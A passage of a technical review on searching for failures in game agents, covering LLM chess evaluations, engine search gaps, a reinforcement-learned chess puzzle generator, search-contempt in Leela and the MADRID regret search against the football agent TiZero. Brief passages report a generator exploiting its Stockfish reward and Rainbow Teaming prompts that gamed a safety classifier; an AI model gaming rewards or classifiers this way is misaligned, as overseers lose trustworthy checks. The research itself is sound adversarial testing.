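| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 54.2% | 10.6% | 55.6% |

Unanswered pairs count against a model, including those lost to technical problems. Kimi had 455 failed calls from rate limits and timeouts, so its percentages are probably too low. But even among pairs with two ordinary scores, excluding rotation, the share that differed by more than 300 centipawns ranged from 13.0 per cent for Claude to 40.9 per cent for Grok. In one colour-swapped pair, Claude put White 450 centipawns behind on both boards. Stockfish gave −447 and +425, so Claude's first score was close and its second had the wrong sign.

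Under rotation, Claude was consistent on only 16 of the 500 pairs and GPT-5.1 on 14. These counts don't support the contrast in the first version of the study, which called Claude robust and GPT-5.1 brittle because GPT-5.1's scores changed by an average of 2,531 centipawns, compared with 627 for Claude. The first version reported this as an "Accuracy-Stability Paradox" because GPT-5.1 was the second most accurate model on ordinary positions. On the other transformations, the most accurate models were generally also the most stable.

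The reference evaluator's search depth also affects which answers look like errors. Hu and colleagues used Stockfish at depth 10 or 12 and allowed for some inconsistency in its scores. In one set of test positions, Stockfish found no forced mates at depth 12, yet 297 of Gemini's 437 numerical answers were extreme enough to amount to claims of a forced mate. At least one of these claims was right. In a position where Gemini and DeepSeek both gave Black a winning mate score, Stockfish found a mate in eight for Black when it searched to depth 18.

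For the language models, the nearest equivalent of search depth is the reasoning they generate before answering. Gemini reasoned by default, while the other five models answered directly. Gemini was also among the least consistent, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show the effect of reasoning. Each model evaluated each input only once, so the results don't show how much its scores would vary on the same board. Running one model repeatedly, with and without reasoning, would be comparable to changing Stockfish's depth.

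## Chess positions that an engine solves only after long search

In the Stockfish experiments, scores that changed with deeper search interfered with the consistency checks. A searcher can also look for such changes on purpose. The target agent is then an engine running a short search, and the reference evaluator is the same engine running a long one. If they disagree about a position, the short search is probably wrong.

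### Measuring the search gap

The search gap is the difference between an engine's judgement of a position after short and after long thinking. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, measured it in several ways. If V₀ is the engine's win rate after the shortest search, V_t the win rate after an amount of search t, and V_T the win rate after the longest search, their main measures are:

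- the simple gap, |V_T − V₀|;
- the area, which adds up |V_T − V_t| over the whole search and so grows when the engine stays wrong for longer;
- the critical point, the smallest t at which |V_T − V_t| falls below a threshold.

Maharaj and colleagues also used a critical depth for moves, which is the depth at which Stockfish first picks the move it prefers at the end of the longest search. For Plaskett's puzzle, they converted Stockfish 14's scores into win probabilities for White of 16.3 per cent at depth 30 and 90.9 per cent at depth 39. The gap between those probabilities is about 75 percentage points, and the critical depth is somewhere from 31 to 39.

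The search gap is convenient because it can be calculated from one long Stockfish search, without a second engine or a pair of related positions. It is also a graded score, so a position-finding method can rank a position that Stockfish solves at depth 18 above one it solves at depth 12.

Comparing a short search with a long one misses any error that lasts through the long search. For example, a search that stopped at depth 30 would have recorded Plaskett's puzzle as lost for White. The best engines still struggle with some known positions after a long search, and this method would miss any that they never get right. The long search can also be wrong where the short one was right, because Stockfish's scores sometimes change again after appearing to settle. Critical depth records only when the engine first picks its final move, so a hard position looks easy if the engine picks that move early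 by luck, drops it and later returns to it.

### A reward for late solutions

Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to compose puzzles that surprise people. They collected 84 positions for tuning and 41 for testing, about half of them counter-intuitive, and checked which measures ranked the counter-intuitive ones first. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

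On the test positions, the critical depth scored 0.74, while the simple gap and the area both scored 0.32. A random order would average about 0.55, and 0.32 is about as low as the score can go with these numbers. The gap and the area probably scored so low because many of the counter-intuitive examples are composed checkmates in which one side has an overwhelming advantage, so the engine's win rate is close to 100 per cent at every depth, even if it takes long to find the mating move. A search based on win rates can therefore find quite different positions from one based on moves.

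The team also tried statistics from AlphaZero, such as how much its search raised the probability of the best move above the network's first guess. These improved the ranking slightly on the tuning positions but not on the test positions, so the final score has only two terms:

score = 0.8 × critical depth − 0.1 × (material captured by the first move) / 9

The critical depth must be scaled down here, because otherwise almost any position would reach the required score of 0.1. Material uses the usual piece values, so capturing a queen, worth 9, lowers the score by 0.1. This second term is included because people look at captures first, and is unrelated to engine errors.

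A puzzle must also have a unique solution. Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances must be at least 0.5 higher after the best move than after the second-best move. If there is a forced mate within 15 moves, no other move may force mate. A board that passes both tests gets a reward of 1, any other legal board gets 0, and an illegal board gets −2.

Together, the two tests nearly match the definition of a failure used for the Go and chess searches. An engine that stops before the critical depth chooses a different move, and if the solution is unique, that move gives up much of the engine's winning chances. The rule for mates is an exception, because a move that misses the mate may still win easily.

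In one of the published puzzles, White gives up both rooks, starting with a check on g6, and puts the queen in the corner on a1. The purpose of these moves becomes clear only with White's fourth move, a quiet bishop move to h6, after which Black cannot stop the attack. A search that ends a few half-moves earlier registers mainly the loss of the rooks.

### Training the generator

Feng and colleagues trained a transformer with 200 million parameters on about 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site that takes them from its users' games. The model writes a position as a line of text, one character at a time. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which Stockfish checks the positions the model writes and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

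The table compares the yields. MaskGIT, the best of the models trained only on Lichess puzzles, fills in the squares in random order. The last column is a new calculation that assumes 22.5 seconds of processor time per board, the average that Feng and colleagues used in their estimate.

| Source of positions | Unique solution | Unique and counter-intuitive | Engine time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
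| Ordinary Lichess games | 4.3% | 0.03% | 21 hours |
| Lichess puzzles | 95.3% | 2.14% | 18 minutes |
| Transformer before reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 0.22% | 2.8 hours |
| MaskGIT | 27.8% | 0.40% | 1.6 hours |
| Transformer after reinforcement learning | about 20% | 2.5% | 15 minutes |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of counter-intuitive positions among boards with a unique solution from about one in 107 to about one in eight, but it did not make unique solutions more common. The comparison with Lichess puzzles favors Lichess because Lichess had already used a great deal of engine time to remove positions without a unique solution. Lichess's supply is also limited to about 20,000 counter-intuitive puzzles a year.

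The conference version of *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* reports that Stockfish checked 28 million boards in the final training run, at 15 to 30 seconds each. This took 175,000 processor hours, or about 43 hours on 4,096 processors. The same checks would have found about 62,000 puzzles at the original rate of 0.22 per cent, and about 700,000 at the final rate. The actual number, before removing repeats, was presumably between the two. The training run was therefore probably worth the processor time, because each check both trained the model and tested a candidate. Earlier and failed runs took much more processor time on top of this.

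### Repeated and crowded boards

Trained on the reward alone, the model soon learned to repeat one successful puzzle, and almost every board then received the full reward. A bonus for less predictable output prevented the repetition, but it also filled the boards with pieces and produced no useful gain in reward.

Feng and colleagues then gave the reward to a board only if at least six characters of its text had to change to turn it into any earlier board. The model met this requirement by moving irrelevant pieces around while keeping the same two-move checkmate. The genetic search for Leela's inconsistencies may have had the same weakness. Feng's team then also compared the first move of the solution and required a minimum level of unpredictability for each board. With all the filters in place, training stayed stable for about 5,000 steps.

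Even with the filters, the rate of new puzzles fell towards zero when the team stopped training the model and kept sampling from it.

To keep the boards realistic, they penalised the model for drifting from its original probabilities and mixed about 100,000 good Lichess puzzles into the training. They also withheld the reward from boards with more pieces of one kind than a player has at the start, such as two white queens. This last rule cut the share of such boards from over 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

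The model also exploited Stockfish by writing positions in which the defender could give a series of pointless checks. Each check and its answer add two half-moves before the real solution, so the critical depth rises although the idea is no harder. Puzzle composers consider such checks a defect, but for someone looking for engine failures they expose a real weakness, though further examples of it add little after the first.

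The score tracks human difficulty to some extent. Across about 1 per cent of the Lichess puzzles, it had a correlation of 0.34 with the puzzles' difficulty ratings, which come from users' attempts to solve them. Eight strong players also rated ten top-scoring puzzles from the trained model at 1.98 out of 3 for counter-intuitiveness, compared with 1.70 for ten from Lichess. The sample was small, and the players found the model's positions less realistic.

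### Eleven positions called adversarial

The conference version has an appendix titled "Puzzles adversarial to chess engines", with 11 positions from the reinforcement-learning runs. Feng and colleagues write that Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line in them, probably because the board has so many pieces. They give no solutions, search times or depths for these positions. The main evidence that such positions need long searches is a remark in the introduction to their puzzle collection that the web version of Stockfish commonly changes its evaluation of them after a few seconds.

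That is weak support for the label. If an engine changes its answer after a few seconds in a browser, its very short search was wrong, but this also happens with many ordinary puzzles. Nobody has shown that Stockfish would get these positions wrong with the time it has in a match.

The explanation is doubtful too. The boards have between 18 and 28 pieces, which is normal for a middlegame, but the mix of pieces is unusual. In seven of the 11 positions, one side has more pieces of some type than it starts with, including three black queens in one case and three black rooks in another. Such positions are possible through promotion but very rare in play, so Stockfish's network was probably trained on few like them. A fair test would compare the critical depths of these boards with those of random boards that have the same pieces, and use a different engine to confirm the solutions.

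### Reaching hard positions through play

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes the tree search of Leela Chess Zero so that it models a weaker opponent. On the engine's turns, the search selects moves by the usual formula. On the opponent's turns, it uses the same formula until a position has received a set number of visits, N_scl. It then freezes each reply's share of the visits and picks replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

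Suppose N_scl is 5 and the opponent's first five visits go four times to reply A and once to reply B. Further search finds that A leaves the player at +0.5, while B refutes the player's move and leaves the player at −0.8. An ordinary search would shift its visits to B, and the value would fall towards −0.8. With the shares frozen at 80% for A and 20% for B, the value settles at 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the move still looks good. This value assumes that the opponent will miss B four times out of five. If N_scl is very large, the method becomes the ordinary search.

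The clearest results come from games in which Leela starts without its queen. The table gives its win rate against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary search gets worse beyond a certain point because it assumes ever better replies and stops choosing moves that set traps. Joshi also reports that Leela's odds-playing bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

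In normal chess, Joshi had Leela play itself with 1,000 visits per move. About 5 per cent of the games had a winner with ordinary search and little randomness, compared with roughly half with search-contempt and N_scl set to 5. Chess is very probably a draw with good play, so each game with a winner should contain at least one serious mistake. Search-contempt also beat an ordinary search by 37 wins to 17, with 46 draws, a lead of 70 Elo points. But the opponent played with added randomness to vary its games, and with only 100 games the true lead could be anywhere from about 20 to 120 points.

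One self-play game shows how the method finds misjudged positions. In a balanced position, ordinary search preferred a quiet rook move for White, while search-contempt pushed a white pawn to d6. Leela's network scored the resulting position at 0.004, almost exactly even, but a long search gave −0.82, close to lost for White.

Joshi estimates from a quick scan of the games that "interesting" positions are 20 to 30 times as common at low values of N_scl. The suggestion that search-contempt could generate puzzles automatically is also untested. A position that Leela misjudges with 5 nodes and judges correctly with 1,000 may be useful for training a network, but people rarely use Leela with 5 nodes.

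### Composed and played positions

The puzzle generator can produce any position, including ones no sensible game would reach, so it needed extra rules to keep it near normal chess. Search-contempt needs no such rules because every position comes from a full game, which also gives Leela a move history as input. But the searcher has less control over which positions turn up, and the games reflect the errors of one network.

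Feng and colleagues measured their yield, while Joshi gives only an impression, so their results don't show which method finds more failures for the same computing time. A comparison would take little computing time because Joshi has published the games. If the 100 games with N_scl at 5 average 80 half-moves, they contain 8,000 positions, and checking them all for unique and counter-intuitive solutions would take about 50 processor hours. Two or three positions would pass at the rate for ordinary Lichess games, and 50 to 70 would pass if Joshi's impression carried over to this test. The published games with ordinary search could serve as a control.

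### Hard for which engine?

Both methods measure difficulty with a single engine, but a position's difficulty can depend heavily on which engine is used. On a version of Plaskett's puzzle that closes a loophole in the original, Stockfish 14 found the forced mate at depth 37, after searching about 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes. Leela had failed to find it after searching 60 million positions.

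Maharaj and colleagues attribute Stockfish's and Leela's difficulties to different causes. White's third move in the solution gives up a knight when White is already behind in material, so Stockfish probably places it late in its move list and searches it less deeply. Leela has trouble from the first move. Its policy gave the correct knight move a probability of 7.4 per cent and a tempting capture 15.8 per cent, and 92.5 per cent of the search then went to the capture. The knight move's benefit appears only once the search has found the whole mating sequence, so no intermediate result shifted the search back to it.

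Once the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes, where Stockfish needed about 500 million. They count this in Leela's favour, but by their conversion, based on the hardware in a 2021 engine tournament, one Leela node takes as much computing as about 1,084 Stockfish nodes. Leela therefore used about 12 times as much computing as Stockfish even with the first move supplied, and 34 times as much in its failed attempt without it.

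Supplying the right first move could help find errors that the search gap misses. Leela's critical point for this puzzle lies beyond 60 million nodes, but after that move is played, its evaluation changes completely within 6 million. A searcher could take candidate moves from Stockfish and have Leela evaluate the position after each one, much as the Go researchers gave their evaluator a hint from the original position. A large difference between Leela's scores before and after a move would expose the error without a longer search from the original position.

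## Football situations in which weaker teams do better

The Go and chess searches could get a better answer from a stronger engine or from more thinking time. Neither was available for TiZero, which plays Google Research Football, a simulated game with eleven players a side. TiZero was the strongest known player of the full game, and extra time would not change its play because it takes each action straight from a neural network without looking ahead. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced MADRID, a method that lets weaker players take over TiZero's team and searches for situations in which they do better than TiZero.

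Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained TiZero, a football-playing program, for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs. One network controls all ten outfield players, and the game's own software controls the goalkeeper. TiZero won 85 per cent of its evaluation matches and lost 6.5 per cent, while the game's hardest built-in bot won 15.6 per cent and lost 59.6 per cent.

### A lower bound on regret

MADRID tests TiZero on levels, each of which is a set of starting positions for the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play lasts at most 128 steps, or 12.8 seconds of a five-minute match, and stops at the first goal. The team under test gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores. V(A, B) is the average result when policy A controls that team and policy B controls its opponents.

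The true regret at a level is

regret = V(best, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

where "best" is the policy that gets the highest average result against TiZero from that start. TiZero controls the opponents in both terms, so a level that offers an easy goal involves no regret if TiZero would score it too.

Nobody has the best policy, but by definition no comparison policy R can do better from that level. So V(best, TiZero) ≥ V(R, TiZero), and subtracting V(TiZero, TiZero) from both sides gives

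regret ≥ V(R, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

Suppose R scores in 60 per cent of games and concedes in 10 per cent, for an average of 0.5. From the same start, TiZero scores in 20 per cent and concedes in 10 per cent, for an average of 0.1. TiZero's regret is then at least 0.4, and it would be 0.9 if a perfect attacker always scored. If R does worse than TiZero, the bound is negative, which is useless because regret can't fall below zero.

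R can be a poor player in general, as long as it does well from this one start. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 comparison policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the game's easy, medium and hard bots. The largest of the 51 differences gives the tightest bound. However, the saved versions all come from one training run, so they probably share many of TiZero's mistakes and can't expose the ones they share.

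The inequality holds for true averages, but the search estimates them from only four games with R and four with TiZero. Suppose R and TiZero each score from a level in half of their games and never concede. The true difference is zero, but the estimate will be 0.5 or higher about 14 per cent of the time (37 in 256). A high estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that there is any regret.

### One level for each part of the field

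MADRID keeps its best levels in an archive, sorted by which of 160 areas of the field the ball starts in and which of 51 comparison policies is used. This gives 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells, each holding at most one level.

The design comes from an algorithm called MAP-Elites. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a review of such methods, explains that MAP-Elites keeps only the best solution found for each cell. The aim of quality-diversity search is a collection of solutions that are all good but differ in ways the designer has chosen in advance. In MADRID, a good solution is a level with high estimated regret. The search works as follows:

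1. Fill some of the cells with random levels, in which every outfield player and the ball start at a random point.
2. Pick a stored level together with its comparison policy.
3. Add Gaussian noise to all 42 coordinates. The initial standard deviation is 0.1, about an eighteenth of the length of the starting area and an eighth of its width.
4. Estimate the regret of the new level by playing it four times with the comparison policy and four times with TiZero.
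5. Find the cell for the new ball position and the same comparison policy. Store the level there if the cell is empty or if the new estimate is higher than the old one.

The experiments used a refinement called CMA-ME, which also learns which changes tend to improve the archive and adjusts the noise to favour them.

Suppose a level with the ball near the left wing has an estimated regret of 0.5. A mutation moves the ball into the next area, where the stored level has an estimate of 0.25. The new level's estimate is 0.75, so it replaces that stored level. Improvements can spread between areas in this way, while the original level stays in its own cell.

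The archive also prevents one successful level from taking over the search, which a few boards could do in the genetic search for Leela's inconsistencies. A new level can replace only the level in its own cell, so the archive keeps a level with the ball in midfield even if every level near the goal has higher regret.

This spreads the queries over different ball positions, but different positions may not expose different weaknesses. If TiZero shoots badly whenever it sprints, that one habit could fill dozens of cells near the goal for each of the 51 comparison policies. Ball position is still convenient because the program can record it without any explanation of why TiZero failed.

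### The cost of the search

Each estimate takes eight games of up to 128 steps each, for a total of at most 1,024 steps, about a third of a full match. In four of these games, TiZero plays itself. Each comparison policy has its own levels, so MADRID has to run new self-play games each time. If it tried the same level with several comparison policies, it could reuse those games, much as the Go search reused its evaluation of the original board.

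A run had 5,000 iterations and four emitters, the parts of CMA-ME that propose new levels. Samvelyan and colleagues don't say how many levels each emitter proposed per iteration. Their pseudocode describes a single search over the whole archive, but their hardware description mentions three random seeds for each of the 51 comparison policies, which suggests separate searches. The table covers both readings, assuming one level per emitter per iteration and no early goals.

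| | One search for all policies | A separate search for each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Levels tested per seed | 20,000 | 1.02 million |
| Tests per archive cell | 2.5 | 125 |
| Simulated steps per seed | 20.5 million | 1.04 billion |
| Graphics-processor days, three seeds | 25.5 | 1,300 |

The last row uses the reported time of about 8.5 days per run on one GPU and ten CPUs, or 147 seconds per iteration. That is a long time to simulate four levels, so the emitters probably proposed more than one level each, which would make the true counts higher. The searches took either 0.7 or 36 per cent as much CPU time as TiZero's training.

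### Regret and scoring rates

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first generated random levels and kept no archive. Its average estimated regret was slightly below zero, as one would expect if TiZero is generally the better player. The second also generated every level from scratch but stored the best ones in an archive. It did about as well as MADRID at first but then did worse, because it couldn't build on the levels it had found.

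The second search is the fairer comparison because its average, like MADRID's, includes only the highest estimate in each cell, whereas the first search's average includes everything it tried. MADRID's lead over the second search shows that mutation helps to find levels with high estimates. Some of that lead could be luck, because mutation may also steer the search towards levels where either team could easily score. Estimates vary most at these levels, so they are more likely to be high by chance.

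In about 90 per cent of MADRID's archived levels, a weaker policy did better than TiZero. This is the share of cells in which a long search found such a level, so it is a poor guide to how often TiZero would be the worse player in a match. The random levels are a better guide, and TiZero did slightly better on those.

The comparison policies scored in about 70 per cent of their games from archived levels, and most of the other games ended without a goal. TiZero averages 3.42 goals per match, or about 0.15 per 128 steps, so the archived levels are unusually good for the attacking team. Many of the highest regrets came from levels with the ball near the opponents' goal, although the search found high estimates all over the field.

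One level, found with the saved version TiZero-048, had an estimated regret of 1.75 out of a possible 2. For the estimate to be that high, TiZero-048 must have scored in its games and TiZero must have conceded in its own, except in one of the eight games, which ended without a goal.

### Eleven weaknesses

The researchers watched the highest-ranked levels and described eleven weaknesses. About half concern finishing. TiZero shot from narrow angles, shot while sprinting, waited so long that the goalkeeper took the ball, ignored better-placed teammates, and ran away from loose balls it could have reached first. When the built-in bots were the comparison policies, TiZero's most common failure was hesitating before a shot. It also passed to clearly offside players and sometimes shot into its own goal. In other levels, its player ran back and forth with the ball, or the whole team ran back to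 defend and left one attacker alone near the opponents' goal.

The two remaining weaknesses are defensive. TiZero's defenders took poor paths towards an attacker, and in one level, three of them failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. TiZero defends in both sets of games used to calculate regret, so its poor defending raises the regret only if the comparison policy exploits it and TiZero, attacking from the same position, does not.

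The time limit may exaggerate the hesitation. A team that keeps the ball for 128 steps and then scores gets 0 in this test. In TiZero's training, delaying a goal by 128 steps reduced its value by only 12 per cent, and the team earned small rewards for keeping the ball and for passing. Some of the patience that MADRID penalises may therefore do little harm in a match of 3,000 steps. The time limit doesn't explain the levels where the goalkeeper takes the ball, and it certainly doesn't explain own goals.

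Samvelyan and colleagues don't report how many archived levels show each weakness. The list is good evidence that TiZero can make these mistakes, but it doesn't show which ones are common.

### Replaying the archive

One check would be to replay the archived levels with new random seeds. Samvelyan and colleagues published videos of the weaknesses but reported no regret or scoring rates from such replays. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that appeared online in December 2025, presents the same experiments with the same settings and numbers and adds no replays.

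Archives of this kind are known to include entries that scored well by luck. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated hopping robot whose best archived controller had an excellent recorded score of 2,648. When the researchers watched it, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell over. The search had tested each controller only once, so a single good run could put a controller in the archive.

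The usual remedy is to retest every stored solution and build a corrected archive from the new scores. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) report that earlier studies scored each solution by the average of 50 new runs, while they used the median of 512. Testing a solution several times before it enters the archive also helps. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), ten tests per candidate made the later drop in scores significantly smaller on every task. MADRID's four repetitions are a weaker form of this protection. *Extract-QD Framework* (Doncieux, 2025) recommends a newer method, Extract-ME, as a reliable first choice for new noisy problems.

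Replaying the top level from each of the 160 areas a hundred times with the comparison policy and a hundred times with TiZero would take at most 4.1 million steps in total, a fifth of the smallest estimate for one search. If both policies scored in half of their games, the standard error of each level's regret would fall from 0.35 to 0.07.

Adding TiZero itself as a comparison policy would be another useful control. Its true advantage over itself is zero at every level, so any estimated regret in its 160 cells would be due to luck. This is worth trying because the published estimates of regret were higher with versions saved late in training, perhaps because those versions play better, but they should also play more like TiZero, which ought to make real differences smaller. If TiZero-048 played exactly like TiZero, an estimate of 1.75 would have at most a 0.3 per cent chance of occurring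 at any one level, but the search tested thousands of levels.

The thesis also applies the archive to language models, where the evaluator has a different problem. In Rainbow Teaming, each cell holds a prompt for one type of harmful request and one style of attack, and a second model judges which of two prompts draws the more harmful answer. Samvelyan also tried replacing this judge with a numerical score from a safety classifier. The resulting prompts did better according to that classifier but worse according to GPT-4, so the search had partly exploited the classifier's errors. Exposing this required a second evaluator, because the classifier could make the same mistake on every replay.

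### Could these situations arise in a match?

MADRID's random levels place each player independently, without regard to team shape. This matters most for the offside finding, because nearly half of the random levels start with an attacker already offside. An attacker in the opponents' half is offside if they are nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, who is normally the last outfield defender. In a random level, at least one attacker is offside whenever the most advanced of the 21 objects (ten attackers, ten defenders and the ball) is an attacker, which has a probability of 10/21, or 48 per cent.

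The levels show that TiZero will pass to an offside player in a strange position. This fault is too narrow to support Samvelyan and colleagues' conclusion that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. Lin and colleagues show TiZero moving its defenders up the field together to catch an opponent offside, and timing an attacker's run to stay onside. Its network also receives a flag for players who are offside.

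The starting conditions are also odd because each level begins at the start of a match, and TiZero's inputs include the number of steps remaining. The network may therefore receive an attack in front of goal when a real match would be at kick-off. Its memory of earlier play is also presumably empty at the start. As with the Go boards whose latest moves were pointless, some of the errors may come from this missing or misleading context rather than from the positions themselves. TiZero's training did include artificial starts near the goal, but mainly in its first stage.

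Samvelyan and colleagues don't test whether the archived levels could occur in a match. This matters less for habits that don't depend on the starting position. For example, TiZero's players sprint all the time, and anyone could check in ordinary matches whether this spoils their shots. For the other weaknesses, a search could start from real matches, as the Go search did, and move the players only slightly. It would save the clock and the network's memory along with the positions.

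## Dividing a fixed number of evaluator queries

MADRID played eight games on every level it tried, even if the level looked hopeless after two. The Go search ran 800 simulations on every variant that passed its filter. When the number of queries is fixed, a search can often do better by using very few on most candidates and many on the rest. The best way to divide them depends on the purpose of the search.

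### Three aims

Someone who wants one clear failure, perhaps to debug the program, should check the most suspicious candidates first and stop when one fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester who knew the failure probability of every starting situation would do best to repeatedly test the one most likely to fail. This makes sense for robots and football, where chance changes the outcome from run to run. A deterministic chess engine gives the same answer every time, so the searcher has to move on to the next candidate.

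Someone who wants to find as many failures as possible keeps searching after the first. Each check then also helps them choose what to check next, because its result changes how likely similar candidates seem to be failures.

Estimating how common failures are requires different checks than finding them does, including some on candidates that look fine. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) shows the difference with 250 random points in a square, where the targets lie near the four corners and the centre. With ten queries, the search method concentrated near targets it had already found. The survey method, which estimates the proportion of targets, avoided the corners because results there gave little information about the rest of the square.

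Results from a search designed for one aim are a poor guide to another. For example, even if half of the most suspicious positions are failures, the target agent may err in only one ordinary position in 10,000.

### Dropping half the candidates at a time

Suppose a searcher has 64 candidate positions and 38,400 evaluator simulations to find the one where the target's move loses the most. An even split gives each position 600 simulations, including the dozens that are obviously not failures.

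*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) studies how to find the best of several options from noisy samples. Its fixed-budget method, sequential halving, splits the budget equally between rounds. In each round, it divides that round's share equally among the remaining candidates and then drops the worse half. With 64 candidates and a budget of 38,400 simulations, there are six rounds of 6,400 simulations each.

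| Round | Candidates | New simulations each | Total each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 32 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 16 | 400 | 700 |
| 4 | 8 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 6 | 2 | 3,200 | 6,300 |

The last two candidates get 3,200 simulations each in the final round, more than five times as many as an even split would give them. If the engine keeps its search tree between rounds, each ends with a total of 6,300.

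The method works because bad candidates are usually easy to recognise. Suppose each simulation were an independent reading of a position's true value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 simulations the standard error is 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish a move that loses half a win from one that loses nothing. Only candidates close to the best need more simulations. Karnin and colleagues proved that their methods need not many more samples than the theoretical minimum.

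A searcher who wants to find several failures can stop halving early. After three rounds, eight candidates and half the budget remain, so each candidate can get another 2,400 simulations.

### Longer search is not repeated sampling

The proof assumes that every sample of a candidate comes from the same distribution, so their average converges to the true value at a known rate. This assumption fits football well, since each new game from the same start is an independent sample. It doesn't fit chess and Go searches, because a longer search covers different continuations, which changes the bias of the score as well as its noise. Running a 100-simulation search eight times with different random seeds would reduce the noise, but if 100 simulations are too few to reach the refutation, all eight runs will miss it.

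Sequential halving can therefore drop the positions a searcher wants. Stockfish 14 solved Plaskett's puzzle only after a long search. If the target misjudged a position like that, the two engines would agree in an early round, and the position would look like a poor candidate.

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) analysed a problem closer to game search, which was to choose the best settings for training a model from the scores of partly trained models. These scores eventually settle, but at an unknown rate, so no method can ever rule out a group of settings with certainty or confirm that it is the best.

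A weaker guarantee can still be proved. Let γ(t) be the largest error a candidate's score can have after t simulations. With the budget above, even spreading chooses a candidate whose final value is within 2γ(600) of the best. For sequential halving the limit is 12γ(100), because it can make a mistake in each of six rounds and the first round gives each candidate only 100 simulations. If γ(t) were 1/√t, the limits would be 0.08 and 1.2, and the second would guarantee nothing because a whole win is worth only 1.

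This is a worst case, and Jamieson and Talwalkar found that halving usually did much better. In one experiment with 100 combinations of settings, it reached the same low error more than ten times as fast as even spreading. Halving also has the advantage in their theory when most candidates are clearly worse than the best. But their experiments concerned model training, and nobody has shown that a failure in Go or chess can be identified from its score as early.

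A more cautious plan would start with a longer search and use fewer rounds. Giving all 64 positions 400 simulations each takes 25,600 simulations and leaves enough for another 1,600 on each of the best eight. The searcher could choose the starting length by checking how many simulations the evaluator needed before each of several confirmed failures stood out.

With millions of candidates, even one simulation each may be too many. *Hyperband* (2016) runs successive halving in repeated rounds and aims for a candidate in the best fraction q instead of the very best. This target suits a failure search, where finding any serious blunder is enough. The method's bounds can hold with far fewer samples than candidates.

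### Choosing the next candidate

Sequential halving treats the candidates as unrelated, but failures in games often come in groups. For example, if an agent fails on one Go position with a misleading stone, it tends to fail on variants of the position that have the same stone. Active search uses such relationships to find as many members of a rare class as possible within a fixed number of queries.

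It needs a model that turns the results so far into a failure probability for every unchecked candidate. Garnett and colleagues used a simple one based on each candidate's nearest neighbours:

probability = (0.1 + checked neighbours that failed) / (1 + checked neighbours)

A candidate with no checked neighbours gets 0.1. A candidate with three checked neighbours, two of which failed, gets 2.1/4, or about 0.53.

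The candidate most likely to fail is the best choice for the last query, but it may not be the best choice for earlier ones. Suppose the searcher has two queries. Positions A and B either both fail or both hold up, with a 30 per cent chance of failing, while an unrelated position C has a 40 per cent chance. Checking C and then A finds 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 failures on average. If the searcher checks A first, they can check B next if A fails, since B is then certain to fail, and C if A holds up. This finds 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 failures on average.

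Garnett and colleagues tested such planning on a database of 38,079 scientific papers, where the targets were 2,198 papers from one conference. With 500 queries, random choice would find an expected 29 targets. Always taking the candidate that the model rated most probable found 167. Planning two queries ahead found 180, and planning three ahead found 187, so most of the gain over random choice came from using a model.

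Planning further ahead quickly becomes impractical. Garnett and colleagues used a bound to rule out candidates that cannot be the best next query, which cut the time for one three-step decision from an estimated 146 days to 15 seconds. A later method, ENS, avoids this planning by assuming that all the queries remaining after the next one will be made at once. It scores each candidate by adding its failure probability to the sum of the highest probabilities that would remain after its result. This gives the right answer in the example with A, B and C.

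The aim also has a weakness, because it counts A and B as two failures even if they are the same mistake on two nearly identical boards. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) gives more credit for a discovery in a rare class than for one in a class the search has already covered well. If the second failure of a kind counted for half, checking A first would be worth 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.73, barely more than starting with C. A searcher would need to decide in advance what makes two failures the same kind, much as the designers of MADRID chose the ball's position for their archive.

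### Choosing how carefully to check

A game engine can judge a position after 100 simulations or 10,000, so the searcher can also choose how many to run for each check. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) combines a fast, unreliable test with a slow, exact one. It counts only targets confirmed by the slow test, so the fast test is useful only for deciding where to use the slow one.

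Their method, MF-ENS, first picks the candidates it would send to the exact test if it had to spend all of its remaining queries now. Let p* be the lowest failure probability in that group. A fast test on an outside candidate is worth something only if a positive result would lift the candidate above p*:

value = average over the fast test's results of max(new probability − p*, 0)

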